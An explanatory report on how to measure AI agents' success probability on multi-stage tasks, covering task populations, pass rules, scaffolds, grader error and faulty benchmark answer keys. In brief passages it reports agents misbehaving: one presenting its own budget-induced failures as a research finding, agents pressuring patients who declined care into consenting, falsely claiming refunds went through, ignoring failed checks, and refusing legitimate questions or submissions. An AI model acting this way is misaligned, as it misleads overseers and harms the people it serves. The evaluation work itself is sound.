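# Measuring AI agent reliability: the probability of completing multi-stage real-world tasks

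## What agent reliability means and what a benchmark score leaves out

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes actions through tools over many steps to reach a goal. Its reliability, in the engineering sense, is the probability that it completes a whole task with the right end result under stated conditions. Companies use agents to change bookings, process refunds and update insurance claims, sometimes with nobody checking the result before it takes effect. Anyone who hands over such work needs to know how often the agent will get it right. Most published figures about AI systems instead measure the share of a fixed set of test items that a system got right, usually on one try each.

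In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of an agent and compared two companies' definitions. OpenAI's stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on a person's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. For measurement, the wording matters less than the fact that an agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model alone only produces text. In an agent, the model proposes an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model before the next step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, says that testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the scaffold together. For this purpose, the same model in a different scaffold counts as a different agent.

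### A hotel booking, from request to end state

Suppose a guest has a hotel booking for two nights and writes, three days before arrival, to move the stay back by a week. The hotel allows free changes until 48 hours before arrival, charges one night's rate after that, and allows no changes at all to prepaid discount bookings. An agent that handles the message has to get through roughly these stages:

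1. Establish who is writing and which booking they mean, and ask for whatever the first message left out.
2. Look up the reservation, with its dates, its rate and the number of guests.
3. Find the part of the policy that applies to this rate at this distance from arrival.
4. Check that a room is free on the new dates, and work out the difference in price and any fee.
5. Tell the guest exactly what will change and what it will cost, and wait for a clear yes.
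6. Change the reservation, and charge or refund the right amount.
7. Record the change and confirm it to the guest.

Tests of this kind often require the fifth stage. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the airline policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before updating the booking database. The agent must also refuse requests that break the rules, so a refusal can be the correct outcome. If our guest has a prepaid discount booking, the agent should leave the reservation unchanged and explain why.

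The stages also depend on one another. An agent that misreads the rate at stage two may complete the other six stages correctly and still charge the wrong fee.

A task is a job of this sort, set up so that an evaluator can give it repeatedly. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines a task as four things: a description in ordinary language, a starting state, a set of tools, and a verifier, which compares the final state with the starting state and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the hotel example, the starting state is the hotel's records before the guest writes. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, beginning from a fresh starting state. Success depends on the final state, whatever the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

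*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) includes a real run from its benchmark of business tasks. A guest asks for a quiet room. The agent searches the hotel's policy documents twice, explains that such requests are free but not guaranteed, and asks for the booking reference and email address. It then looks up the booking, the guest's profile and any earlier support tickets. It adds "quiet room" to the booking and, because a ticket on the same matter is already open, marks that ticket as solved instead of opening another. This task is fairly simple for the benchmark, where booking tasks take 8.8 actions on average and as many as 19. The agent has to follow a policy of nearly 3,700 words and has 38 tools, ten of which can change records.

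### Reliability as engineers define it

Engineers measure reliability as the probability that an item performs as required over a time interval, under given conditions. This definition comes from the entry *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. R(t) is the probability for an interval from time zero to t. A pump with R(1,000 hours) = 0.95 has a 95% chance of running for a thousand hours without failure. According to *Reliability (glossary)* (2025) in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, such a figure is meaningful only if the function, the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, and the time scale are explicit.

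Three of the four carry over to the hotel job easily enough. The function is to leave the hotel's records in the correct state and deal with the guest as the policy requires. The conditions include the model version, the scaffold, the tools, the starting records, the guest's behavior and any limit on steps or cost. Failure is any outcome that misses a requirement, including one with a change nobody asked for.

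The time scale is less obvious for an agent, which does not wear out over hours as a pump does. But Electropedia also allows intervals measured in operating cycles or distance, provided engineers state the unit, and SEBoK adds landings. For an agent, the natural unit is one task. Engineers also usually assume that the item is in working order when the interval begins, and the equivalent for an agent is starting each run from a fresh state.

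The success probability, p, is the chance that one run of a given agent completes a given task under stated conditions. If p is 0.9 for the guest's request, about 90 of 100 runs from the same starting records would end with the right dates, the right charge and nothing else changed.

The value of p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 partly because language models normally pick each piece of text by a weighted random draw, and one different word early on can change the rest of the run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that some variation remains even at temperature zero, the setting that removes this deliberate randomness, because the arithmetic inside the model can come out slightly differently depending on how busy the servers are. The guest adds further variation by wording replies differently from run to run.

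Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition applies directly to agents, for three reasons. Failure is ambiguous, because an agent may reach the correct outcome by an unsafe route or produce something that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated rule. The demands on an agent are open-ended, so there is no fixed distribution of tasks from which to calculate a failure rate. Conditions also shift as software, data and users change. These are strong objections to a single reliability figure for an agent in general, but they are much weaker for the hotel job, where an evaluator can write down the records, the policy and the pass rule before the first run. The probability is then well defined, but only for that job under those conditions. How well it predicts performance with next spring's guests and a revised policy has to be tested separately.

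Some researchers, including Rabanser and colleagues, use "reliability" more broadly to mean a profile of consistency, robustness, predictability and severity of failures, which they try to keep separate from the success rate. The two meanings can conflict, since an agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent but has a success probability of zero.

### What a benchmark score is

A static benchmark tests a system on a fixed set of items under fixed conditions and summarises the results in one score. This capability score is the share of items the system gets right, usually from one run per item.

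The older form of static benchmark is a set of questions with fixed answers. One example is GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult multiple-choice questions in the natural sciences. NIST, the US standards agency, used it with BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite to evaluate 22 language models. The system answers each question, and a program compares the answer with the key. Answering a question changes nothing in the world, and a mistake on one question does not affect the next.

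Agent benchmarks replace the questions with tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a reported fault in a piece of open-source software and passes if its repair makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any that worked before. The agent acts over many steps, so the score comes closer to measuring reliability. The benchmark is still static because of how it is run. Rabanser and colleagues report that evaluators typically run the set once, in an environment with one database layout and one set of tools, and report a single number. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calls that number the single-run resolution rate, which is the number of tasks solved in the run divided by the number in the set. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the longer study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare the practice to stress-testing a car once in perfect weather and declaring it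 safe. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, treats agent tests as a separate case in its best-practice guidance because they raise further questions about reliability, the design of the scaffold and the set-up of the test environment.

If a single run of task i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected capability score on a benchmark of N tasks is the average of these probabilities, (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N. Very different sets of probabilities can have the same average.

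### Two agents with the same score

Two hypothetical agents repeatedly attempt the same ten booking tasks. Agent A always solves the same five and never solves the others, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt.

| | Success probability, tasks 1–5 | Success probability, tasks 6–10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

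Averaging over more runs doesn't distinguish the two agents, because both averages approach 50%. A single pass through the ten tasks doesn't help much either. A scores five every time, while B scores exactly five in about a quarter of passes and between three and seven in roughly nine out of ten. When B scores five, the evaluator sees five successes and five failures, just as with A. To tell the agents apart, the evaluator has to run a second pass and compare it with the first task by task. A will repeat its first results exactly, while B has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so.

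A hotel manager who uses A can find out where it fails. If the five tasks it always fails all involve group bookings, the manager can send those to the staff, leave the rest to A, and have no more failures on these tasks. The manager can't divide the work this way with B, which may complete a guest's change in May and botch the same request in June. Somebody has to check every result, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Rabanser and colleagues likewise note that targeted repairs and guardrails are possible when failures fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when they vary from run to run. Given three requests of a kind that A can handle, A is certain to complete all three, while B has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, chance of doing so.

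B can be the better choice when failures are harmless and easy to spot, because the user can let it try again. Three tries give B an 87.5% chance of at least one success on any of the ten tasks, while A fails the same five however often it tries. A programmer with good automatic tests might well prefer B, but a hotel can hardly keep retrying a booking change if each attempt may charge the guest's card. Evaluators measure the first kind of reliability with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs, and the second with pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed. A's advantage also depends on knowing which tasks it fails. A manager with no record of earlier runs has a 50% chance of success with either agent on a task drawn at random from the ten.

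### What the score leaves out

As the two-agent case shows, running each task once doesn't reveal whether an agent would complete the same task again. A benchmark made of single questions doesn't measure whole-task completion, because an agent that answers a high share of them correctly may still fail to get through seven dependent stages in a row and arrive at the right booking. A grader that checks only the main result misses side effects, so an agent can pass if it moves the guest's stay correctly but skips the identity check or alters another guest's record. A score from one wording and one environment doesn't show how the agent would perform if a guest wrote "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning" or the booking system started returning dates in a new format. Finally, a benchmark average usually gives every task the same weight, but the mix of tasks in real use is rarely so even. If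 agent A's five good tasks made up 90% of a hotel's requests, agent A would succeed nine times out of ten, while agent B would still succeed five times out of ten.

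## Choosing the tasks and stating what counts as success

Every success probability, like agent A's success rate at the hotel, depends on a population of tasks, the full set of jobs the figure is meant to cover. Before choosing any tasks, an evaluator has to define that population precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a given job belongs to it.

Take an online shop that is thinking of giving its refunds to an agent. "Refunds" is too vague. "Refund requests that customers emailed in English between July and September, for orders under $500" will do, and the shop already holds a list of them. The evaluator can draw tasks from that list at random, so that the agent's results on the sample estimate its results on the whole. Suppose the requests fall into three kinds:

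| Kind of request | Share of requests | Agent's success probability |
|---|---|---|
| One unopened item | 70% | 95% |
| Part of a discounted order | 20% | 80% |
| Dispute over damage | 10% | 40% |

The success probability for the population is the sum of each kind's share times its probability, which is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 86.5%. An evaluator may prefer to draw 50 tasks of each kind to learn something about the rare disputes. The plain average of that sample would be about 72%, so the evaluator has to weight each kind by its true share before reporting a figure. Leaving out the disputes because they are awkward to grade would raise the result to about 92%.

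Nobody has such a list for office work in general, so builders of broad benchmarks have to construct a population of tasks from some classification of jobs, and they disagree about which one to use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, a US database of occupations. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and it leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible population for tracking the best models, but a property manager can't learn much from a score on it. Builders can use records of what people ask agents to do, where these exist, to set better shares for each kind of task.

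### What to fix before the first run

Once the evaluator has drawn a task, its success probability still depends on the conditions of the run. For one refund, a full specification might look like this:

| What to fix | In the refund task |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A coat delivered nine days ago, $120 paid by card, no refund so far |
| Goal | The customer's email, word for word, and the shop's standing instructions |
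| Tools | Order lookup, policy search, card refund, email |
| Scaffold | One version of the software, with its prompts and memory settings |
| Time and token budget | Ten minutes and 200,000 tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes |
| Human help allowed | The customer answers questions; no member of staff steps in |
| Required end state | $120 back on the same card, the order marked as refunded, a confirmation sent |
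| Forbidden side effects | No second refund, no change to any other order, no customer data sent elsewhere |

The last two rows together make up the pass rule. The evaluator should write them before seeing any results, because it is easy to excuse a missing confirmation email after seeing that a favored agent didn't send one.

### All-or-nothing success and partial credit

Suppose the refund has five stages: confirm who the customer is, find the order, check the policy, work out the amount, and pay it. The evaluator gives each stage a check, c₁ to c₅, which equals 1 if the agent got that stage right and 0 if not. Partial credit is the average of the checks, (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅) / 5. All-or-nothing success is their product, c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ × c₅, which is 1 only if every check is 1.

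An agent handling a refund might complete four of five stages correctly, then tell the customer that the money is on its way even though the payment system rejected its last request. Partial credit gives this run 80%, while multiplying the stage scores gives 0. The customer has no money and may be worse off than if the agent had done nothing, because someone who believes a refund is coming stops asking for it.

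Average partial credit can differ greatly from the probability of success, even over many runs. Suppose a task has five equally weighted stages, one of which is a payment. An agent that gets only the payment wrong in all of 100 runs averages 80% credit, as does an agent that gets every stage right in 80 runs and every stage wrong in the other 20. The first agent's success probability is 0%, and the second's is 80%. Giving the payment more weight would lower the first agent's average, but not to 0%, because its runs would still earn credit for the other four stages.

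In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents the regular work of their own research organization, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, yet Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Some rubric items are also easier than others, so an agent that meets 65% of them may have handled much less than 65% of the task's difficulty.

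Partial credit is still worth recording. If an agent always fails at the payment stage, repairing one tool might raise its success probability from zero to nearly one, and an engineer can use the stage scores to find the problem. Stage scores also help to rank agents that fail almost everything. But the product of the check results is the right measure for deciding whether to hand over the work, provided that every check is necessary. A useful test for each check is whether the customer or the shop would reject the result if that check alone had failed. A check for exact wording in the confirmation email, for example, will fail runs that any customer would be happy with.

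### Healthcare cases from start to finish

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), also written CHI-Bench, applies an all-or-nothing rule to tasks in American healthcare administration. It has 75 tasks, 25 in each of three areas. In prior authorization, the agent works for a clinic that needs an insurer's approval before giving a treatment. In utilization management, it works for the insurer and reviews such a request. In care management, it acts as a nurse who contacts a patient, carries out assessments and writes a care plan.

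The agent works in a simulation of 20 healthcare applications using 87 tools, and has a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, medical guidelines and insurance rules. It has to find the relevant policy, apply it to the patient's chart, and bring the case to a final status. Some stages are conversations, such as one with a doctor on the insurer's side. Handoffs are final, so an agent can't take back an incomplete packet after submitting it. A person needs 21 steps on average to finish a task, and at most 40.

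A run passes only if it satisfies both parts of the grader. A program checks the simulation's stored records, and a language model judges the written work against a rubric. The benchmark also produces a fractional score, used only for diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and scaffold, with three runs per task. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, passed 28.0% of its runs (95% confidence interval about 20% to 37%) and passed all three runs on only 18.7% of the tasks. It passed 41.3% of its runs on the insurer's side and 18.7% on the clinic's. Of the 5,886 failed runs across all combinations, 35.4% came from errors of medical or procedural judgment, and in another 23.3% the agent never took a required final action, such as submitting the request. None of the combinations used a Fable or GPT-6 model, so these percentages describe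 an earlier generation of agents and are now less informative than the comparisons between conditions.

### How the conditions move the number

The scaffold alone can change a model's pass rate several-fold. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with freely available weights, passed 3.1% of its χ-Bench runs in a scaffold called DeepAgents, 10.2% in OpenClaw and 15.6% in Hermes. Chen and colleagues trace some of the DeepAgents failures to a single malformed tool call that ended the run.

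An agent's tools and reference material can raise or lower its success rate. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same tools as typed commands instead of structured calls, its success rate fell from 32.0% to 25.3% on insurer reviews but rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on care management. Removing the procedural part of the handbook cut success on insurer reviews to 17.3%. On the clinic's side, an agent with only half the handbook did slightly worse than one with none, because it kept verifying details and then refused to submit.

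The starting state affects success even when the case stays the same. Chen and colleagues put all 25 cases of an area into one long session, where the agent could take them in any order. GPT-5.5's success on insurer reviews dropped from 32.0% to 2.7%, and the average for the two agents tested this way was 3.8% across the three areas. The agents tended to open many cases at once, save partial work, and finish few. A company that plans to leave an agent running through a queue all day should test it that way, because results from fresh sessions would greatly overstate its success rate.

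A single sentence in the goal can also affect results. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has agents analyze factory data in which some checks fail, and the analysis should stop when one does. Telling Claude Fable 5.1 explicitly that it was allowed to stop raised its share of correct decisions at failed checks from 17% to 44%, and its decisions at passed checks were as good as before.

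Giving an agent more time and money usually raises its success rate, up to a point. χ-Bench stops each run after 30 minutes. In about one in six failed runs, the agent got stuck, gave up or closed the case too early, and nearly half of those runs had run out of time. A longer limit would let some of them succeed, though an agent that keeps repeating the same steps will use up any amount of time. Human help raises the success rate more predictably. If a clerk may answer one question per refund, the agent will complete more refunds, but the result then measures the agent and the clerk together, and the evaluator should report the clerk's minutes alongside it.

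Adding a requirement or a prohibition to the pass rule can turn a pass into a failure but not a failure into a pass. In one χ-Bench experiment, a GPT-5.5 agent on the clinic's side had succeeded in 30.4% of its runs on 23 tasks. When Chen and colleagues put a second GPT-5.5 agent on the insurer's side and required both sides' work to be correct, no run passed. Whether the rule covers side effects can matter just as much. In 337 of the failed runs, the agent responded to a patient who had declined a care program by rewording and widening the offer until the patient said yes. Such a run could have passed under a rule that required only recorded consent and a finished care plan.

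### Freelance projects measured against a professional's work

χ-Bench can write down its required end states because policy settles most of them. Nobody can do that for a logo or an animated advertisement. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, took a different approach and compared the agent's work with what a paid professional had produced from the same brief.

The Remote Labor Index began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and removed those that didn't suit a standard test. It then posted a job in each remaining category and bought samples of past work from the freelancers it hired. These 358 freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform and supplied 550 projects. After several rounds of review and some additions from other sources, the final set had 240 projects in 23 categories, including video,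 product design, architecture and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The working times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs, which is some evidence that the selection did not favor short projects.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project but abandoned it because a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Instead, three trained evaluators independently compare the agent's work with a human professional's. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned job and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The standard for each project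 is therefore one particular freelancer's work, and if that work has small flaws, the evaluators forgive similar flaws in the agent's. A second freelancer given the same brief wouldn't always pass either, so humans would also score below 100%.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Many failures were basic. Evaluators found incomplete work in 35.7% of submissions and corrupted files in 17.6%, and one video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

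Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from more generous test conditions. In the 2025 tests, the agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and one of the scaffolds stopped after an hour by default. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The 15.8% figure is the relevant one for a buyer who can have all of this for $150, but the rise overstates how much the models themselves improved, and the published figures don't show by how much.

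An evaluation also needs a rule for how to count tasks left unfinished when a run is interrupted. Fable 5's first published rate was 16.1%, but the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have lowered the rate to 14.6%.

### Tasks that are easy to check and work that is not

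An evaluator who wants a dependable verdict tends to choose tasks with one clear answer, but real work often has none. Chen and colleagues, for example, generated 523 candidate tasks and kept the 172 in which every expected action followed from a policy they could cite and a reference solution reached a single valid end state. They chose the final 75 from these. Their criteria excluded cases that the policy doesn't quite cover, which a nurse at an insurer also gets.

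The Remote Labor Index has a looser pass rule, but each judgment takes a trained person about 11 minutes. It too leaves out much of ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that need conversation with the client, jobs done in teams, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also made sure that each brief contained everything the agent would need, though a real client's first message rarely does.

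Cleaning of this kind probably makes success more likely. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on those requiring judgment or the ability to pick up a style from examples. But other choices make success less likely. Mazeika and colleagues dropped content writing partly because AI could already do many of its projects, and Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Dropping solved tasks keeps a benchmark useful for comparing new models, but the score then underestimates success on the original body of work. Because the combined effect of these choices can make the score too high or too low, an evaluator should publish the exclusions with it.

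The choice of tasks and standard can affect the results more than the choice of model. Fable 5.2 matched or beat a paid professional on 41.3% of the freelance projects, but neither it nor the five other models met the standard for an Epoch employee in the tests Hong described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

### Ambiguous tasks, impossible tasks and refusals

Suppose a customer who bought two coats writes, "Please refund the coat." If only a refund for one particular coat counts as a pass, the agent has to guess, and its result depends on luck. The evaluator can rewrite the email, accept either coat, or let the agent ask a simulated customer. A good clerk would ask, so a test that allows questions is closer to the real job. The instructions for the Remote Labor Index told agents not to ask any questions, which is fair given complete briefs, but it means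 agents can't earn credit for noticing missing information.

Some tasks are impossible by mistake, because a tool is broken or the pass rule contradicts the instructions. These tasks lower every agent's score without providing any information about the agents. Peng and colleagues guard against this by running a reference solution, which must get full marks on every task, and an agent that does nothing, which must get zero.

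Other tasks are impossible on purpose, like changing a prepaid hotel booking, and the pass rule should count a correct refusal as a success. But agents can then pass without any judgment. If 20 of 100 refund requests break the shop's policy, an agent that refuses every request succeeds 20% of the time, and one that grants every request succeeds 80% of the time, even though it pays all 20 refunds it should have refused. Something similar may have happened in χ-Bench's long sessions, where neither agent submitted any authorization requests on the clinic's side, yet both scored 8%, presumably on cases that called for no submission.

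The remedy is to test both kinds of case and report them separately. Peng and colleagues' benchmark covers factory quality control, where an engineer must show, for example, that a measuring gauge is trustworthy before analyzing its readings. They made pairs of tasks that are identical up to a check, with data that pass the check in one version and fail it in the other. Across 13 models, agents made the right decision 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% when it failed. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly reported the failed check and then ran the analysis anyway. An overall score would hide most of the gap between the two cases, since an agent that always carried on would be right at 248 of the benchmark's 300 decisions.

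The 19% also depends on a strict rule about side effects. Peng and colleagues count a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the failed checks. That is still high, but much lower than the 81% error rate under the strict rule. The strict rule suits settings where the action itself does harm, such as making a payment. For a calculation that nobody sees, it is probably fairer to judge the report.

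A refusal counts as a success only when the specification calls for one. Claude Fable 5's safeguards make it decline some scientific questions, including legitimate test questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests in which the company Vals AI passed the declined questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The score on GPQA-Diamond was 93.18% with that fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The higher figure is correct for a customer who has the fallback switched on, but it measures two models working together.

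## Checking whether a run succeeded

A grader, which can be a program, a language model or a person, applies the pass rule to each run. Any run it misgrades is counted wrongly in the measured success rate.

### Programs, language models and people as graders

A program compares the final state with the required one. For the refund on the coat, it can look up the payment, confirm that $120 went back to the right card, and search the records for changes to other orders. It costs almost nothing to run and nearly always gives the same verdict when run again. *Veritas* (2026), a study of program graders, found unstable verdicts on only two of 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. But a program checks only what its author thought of, so it can miss side effects and may fail an agent that solves the problem in a good but unforeseen way.

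A language model can judge things that have no exact answer, such as whether a confirmation email is clear, and it can read the full record of a run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) applied automated log analysis to airline customer-service runs. In one run, the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method, although the customer's budget was $1,000. A program that compares end states would give that run the same 0 as one in which the agent did nothing. Rabanser and colleagues similarly use a language model to look for broken rules. A model that reads only the conversation may accept an agent's false claim that a refund has gone through, so it needs the payment records too. Its verdicts can also change with the wording of its instructions. Evaluators should compare a sample of the verdicts with human ones before relying on the rest.

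A human expert can judge whether the work is fit for use, including by criteria that nobody wrote down beforehand. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree. A majority vote helps, which is one reason to have three evaluators per project, as the Remote Labor Index does. If each evaluator is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that all three share, such as overlooking a corrupted file that none of them opened.

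### How grader errors change the measured rate

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of successful runs that it passes, and specificity is the share of failed runs that it fails. If the true success probability is p, then over many runs

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first product counts good runs that pass, and the second counts bad runs that pass as well. Solving for p gives

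p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. It would report these results, in rounded figures:

| True success probability | Observed rate | True failures per 1,000 runs | Reported failures per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 950 | 858 |
| 60% | 61% | 400 | 390 |
| 90% | 87% | 100 | 135 |
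| 99% | 94% | 10 | 59 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 1 | 51 |

When the agent's true success rate is 60%, the grader's errors nearly cancel. In 1,000 runs, it wrongly fails 30 good ones and wrongly passes 40 bad ones. At 99%, there are so few bad runs that wrongly passing some of them does little to offset the good runs it fails, and the reported failure rate is nearly six times the true one. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a tenth as many failures as one that succeeds 99% of the time, yet their observed success rates differ by less than one percentage point. Grader error therefore matters most at high reliability, when a company might consider letting an agent work unsupervised.

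The formula for p can't fully correct this, because the evaluator also has to estimate the grader's sensitivity. Checking the grader on 200 runs known to have succeeded would give a sensitivity of 95%, plus or minus about three points. An observed rate of 94% would then imply a success probability of about 96% if the sensitivity is 98%, but an impossible 103% if it is 92%.

It works better to have a person review the verdicts most likely to be wrong. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, those are the failure verdicts. Only 59 of 1,000 runs are marked as failures, and the reviewer can correct the verdicts on the roughly 49 that succeeded. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the reviewer would check the passes, since two-thirds of them are wrong.

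### Faulty answer keys in τ-bench

The calculation assumes that grading errors occur at random across runs. In practice, they often come from a single task with a wrong answer key, which causes every correct run to be marked as a failure. Running that task more times does not reduce the error.

The best-known case is τ-bench, which has 50 airline tasks and preceded τ²-Bench. In an audit at Amazon, *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found answer keys in the benchmark's airline and retail tasks that contradict the policy the agent has to follow. In one airline task, the policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. The customer wants neither, but the answer key requires a $150 certificate as compensation, so an agent can pass only by breaking the policy. In a retail task, the key requires exchanging a product for an identical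 one, which the shop forbids. Other retail customers ask to pay "with the credit card" when they have several on file.

Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, which cites this audit, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults in grading or specification. If every fault caused a correct outcome to be graded as a failure, a perfect agent would score 52%. The actual effect is smaller because some of the tasks are only ambiguous, and an agent can guess the intended outcome.

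*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much faulty tasks can lower a measured success rate. One agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded in 39.6% of its runs on all the airline tasks, 49.4% when tasks with wrong answer keys were excluded, and 52.3% when tasks with faulty customer instructions were excluded too. Wrong answer keys also reversed the ranking of two GPT-4o agents. On all 50 tasks, an agent that reviewed its own work beat a plainer one by 44.8% to 42.4%, but without the tasks that had wrong answer keys, the plainer agent led by 55.3% to 51.7%. A company choosing between them on the original benchmark would probably have picked the worse one.

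Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. Rabanser and colleagues instead use only the 26 sound airline tasks for their main results.

### Auditing a benchmark before trusting it

Researchers have since published checklists and procedures for finding such faults. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) cites a 2025 rubric by Zhu and colleagues and describes a procedure for auditing Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For each task, the auditors collect the specification, records of earlier runs, and users' online complaints. They then write a report with the type of defect, the evidence and a proposed repair, and the benchmark's maintainers decide whether to accept the repair. The maintainers released the accepted repairs as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Before the repairs, some of these tasks ran into memory or disk limits, so a good agent could fail them for reasons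 unrelated to its work.

Several checks need no judgment because the evaluator already knows what the verdict should be. Peng and colleagues, for example, do trial runs with a reference solution and with an agent that does nothing. *Veritas* adds slightly wrong solutions, which must fail, and repeated grading, which must give the same verdict each time. When *Veritas* ran the reference solutions for 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, 22 failed the tasks' tests and ten produced no verdict. *Veritas* attributes these problems to how it set up the tasks on its own machines, but an evaluator who skipped the check would have blamed the agent. In τ²-Bench, *Veritas* found about two dozen airline tasks in which the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so the grader can't distinguish a correct refusal from an agent that did no work.

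A reference solution can't reveal a mistake that it shares with the grader. The $150 certificate would pass this check because the same answer key determines both the reference solution and what counts as a pass. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traced such errors in benchmarks where agents apply written rules. To find them, somebody has to read the policy and work out the answer from scratch.

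Language models can do part of that reading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the policy, the answer key and the full record of a failed τ-bench run. The models had to decide whether the agent had made a real error or the key conflicted with the policy or with what the tools had returned. The procedure skips runs that passed, so it finds only wrongly failed runs, and wrongly passed runs need a separate search. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* reports that the UTBoost project added tests to SWE-bench and found that the original ones had accepted incorrect repairs.

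### Passing the tests and being good enough to use

Even a grader that makes no mistakes may check for less than the user needs. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, ran two studies comparing automatic tests with human review of the same code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues (requests for a fix or new feature) from two large open-source projects. The projects' programmers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent did not see the tests that those programmers had written. Its code passed all of the tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

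METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions in full, one run per issue, to judge whether each could go into the project as it stood. None could, including the four that had passed every test. The agent had written inadequate tests for all four. Three also had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar conventions, and one still had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took, so the agent had saved some labor without completing the task.

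Four passing submissions is a very small sample. The reviewers came from METR, not from the projects, and knew that an AI had written the code. Both projects have unusually strict standards, so a company's internal script might have passed more easily.

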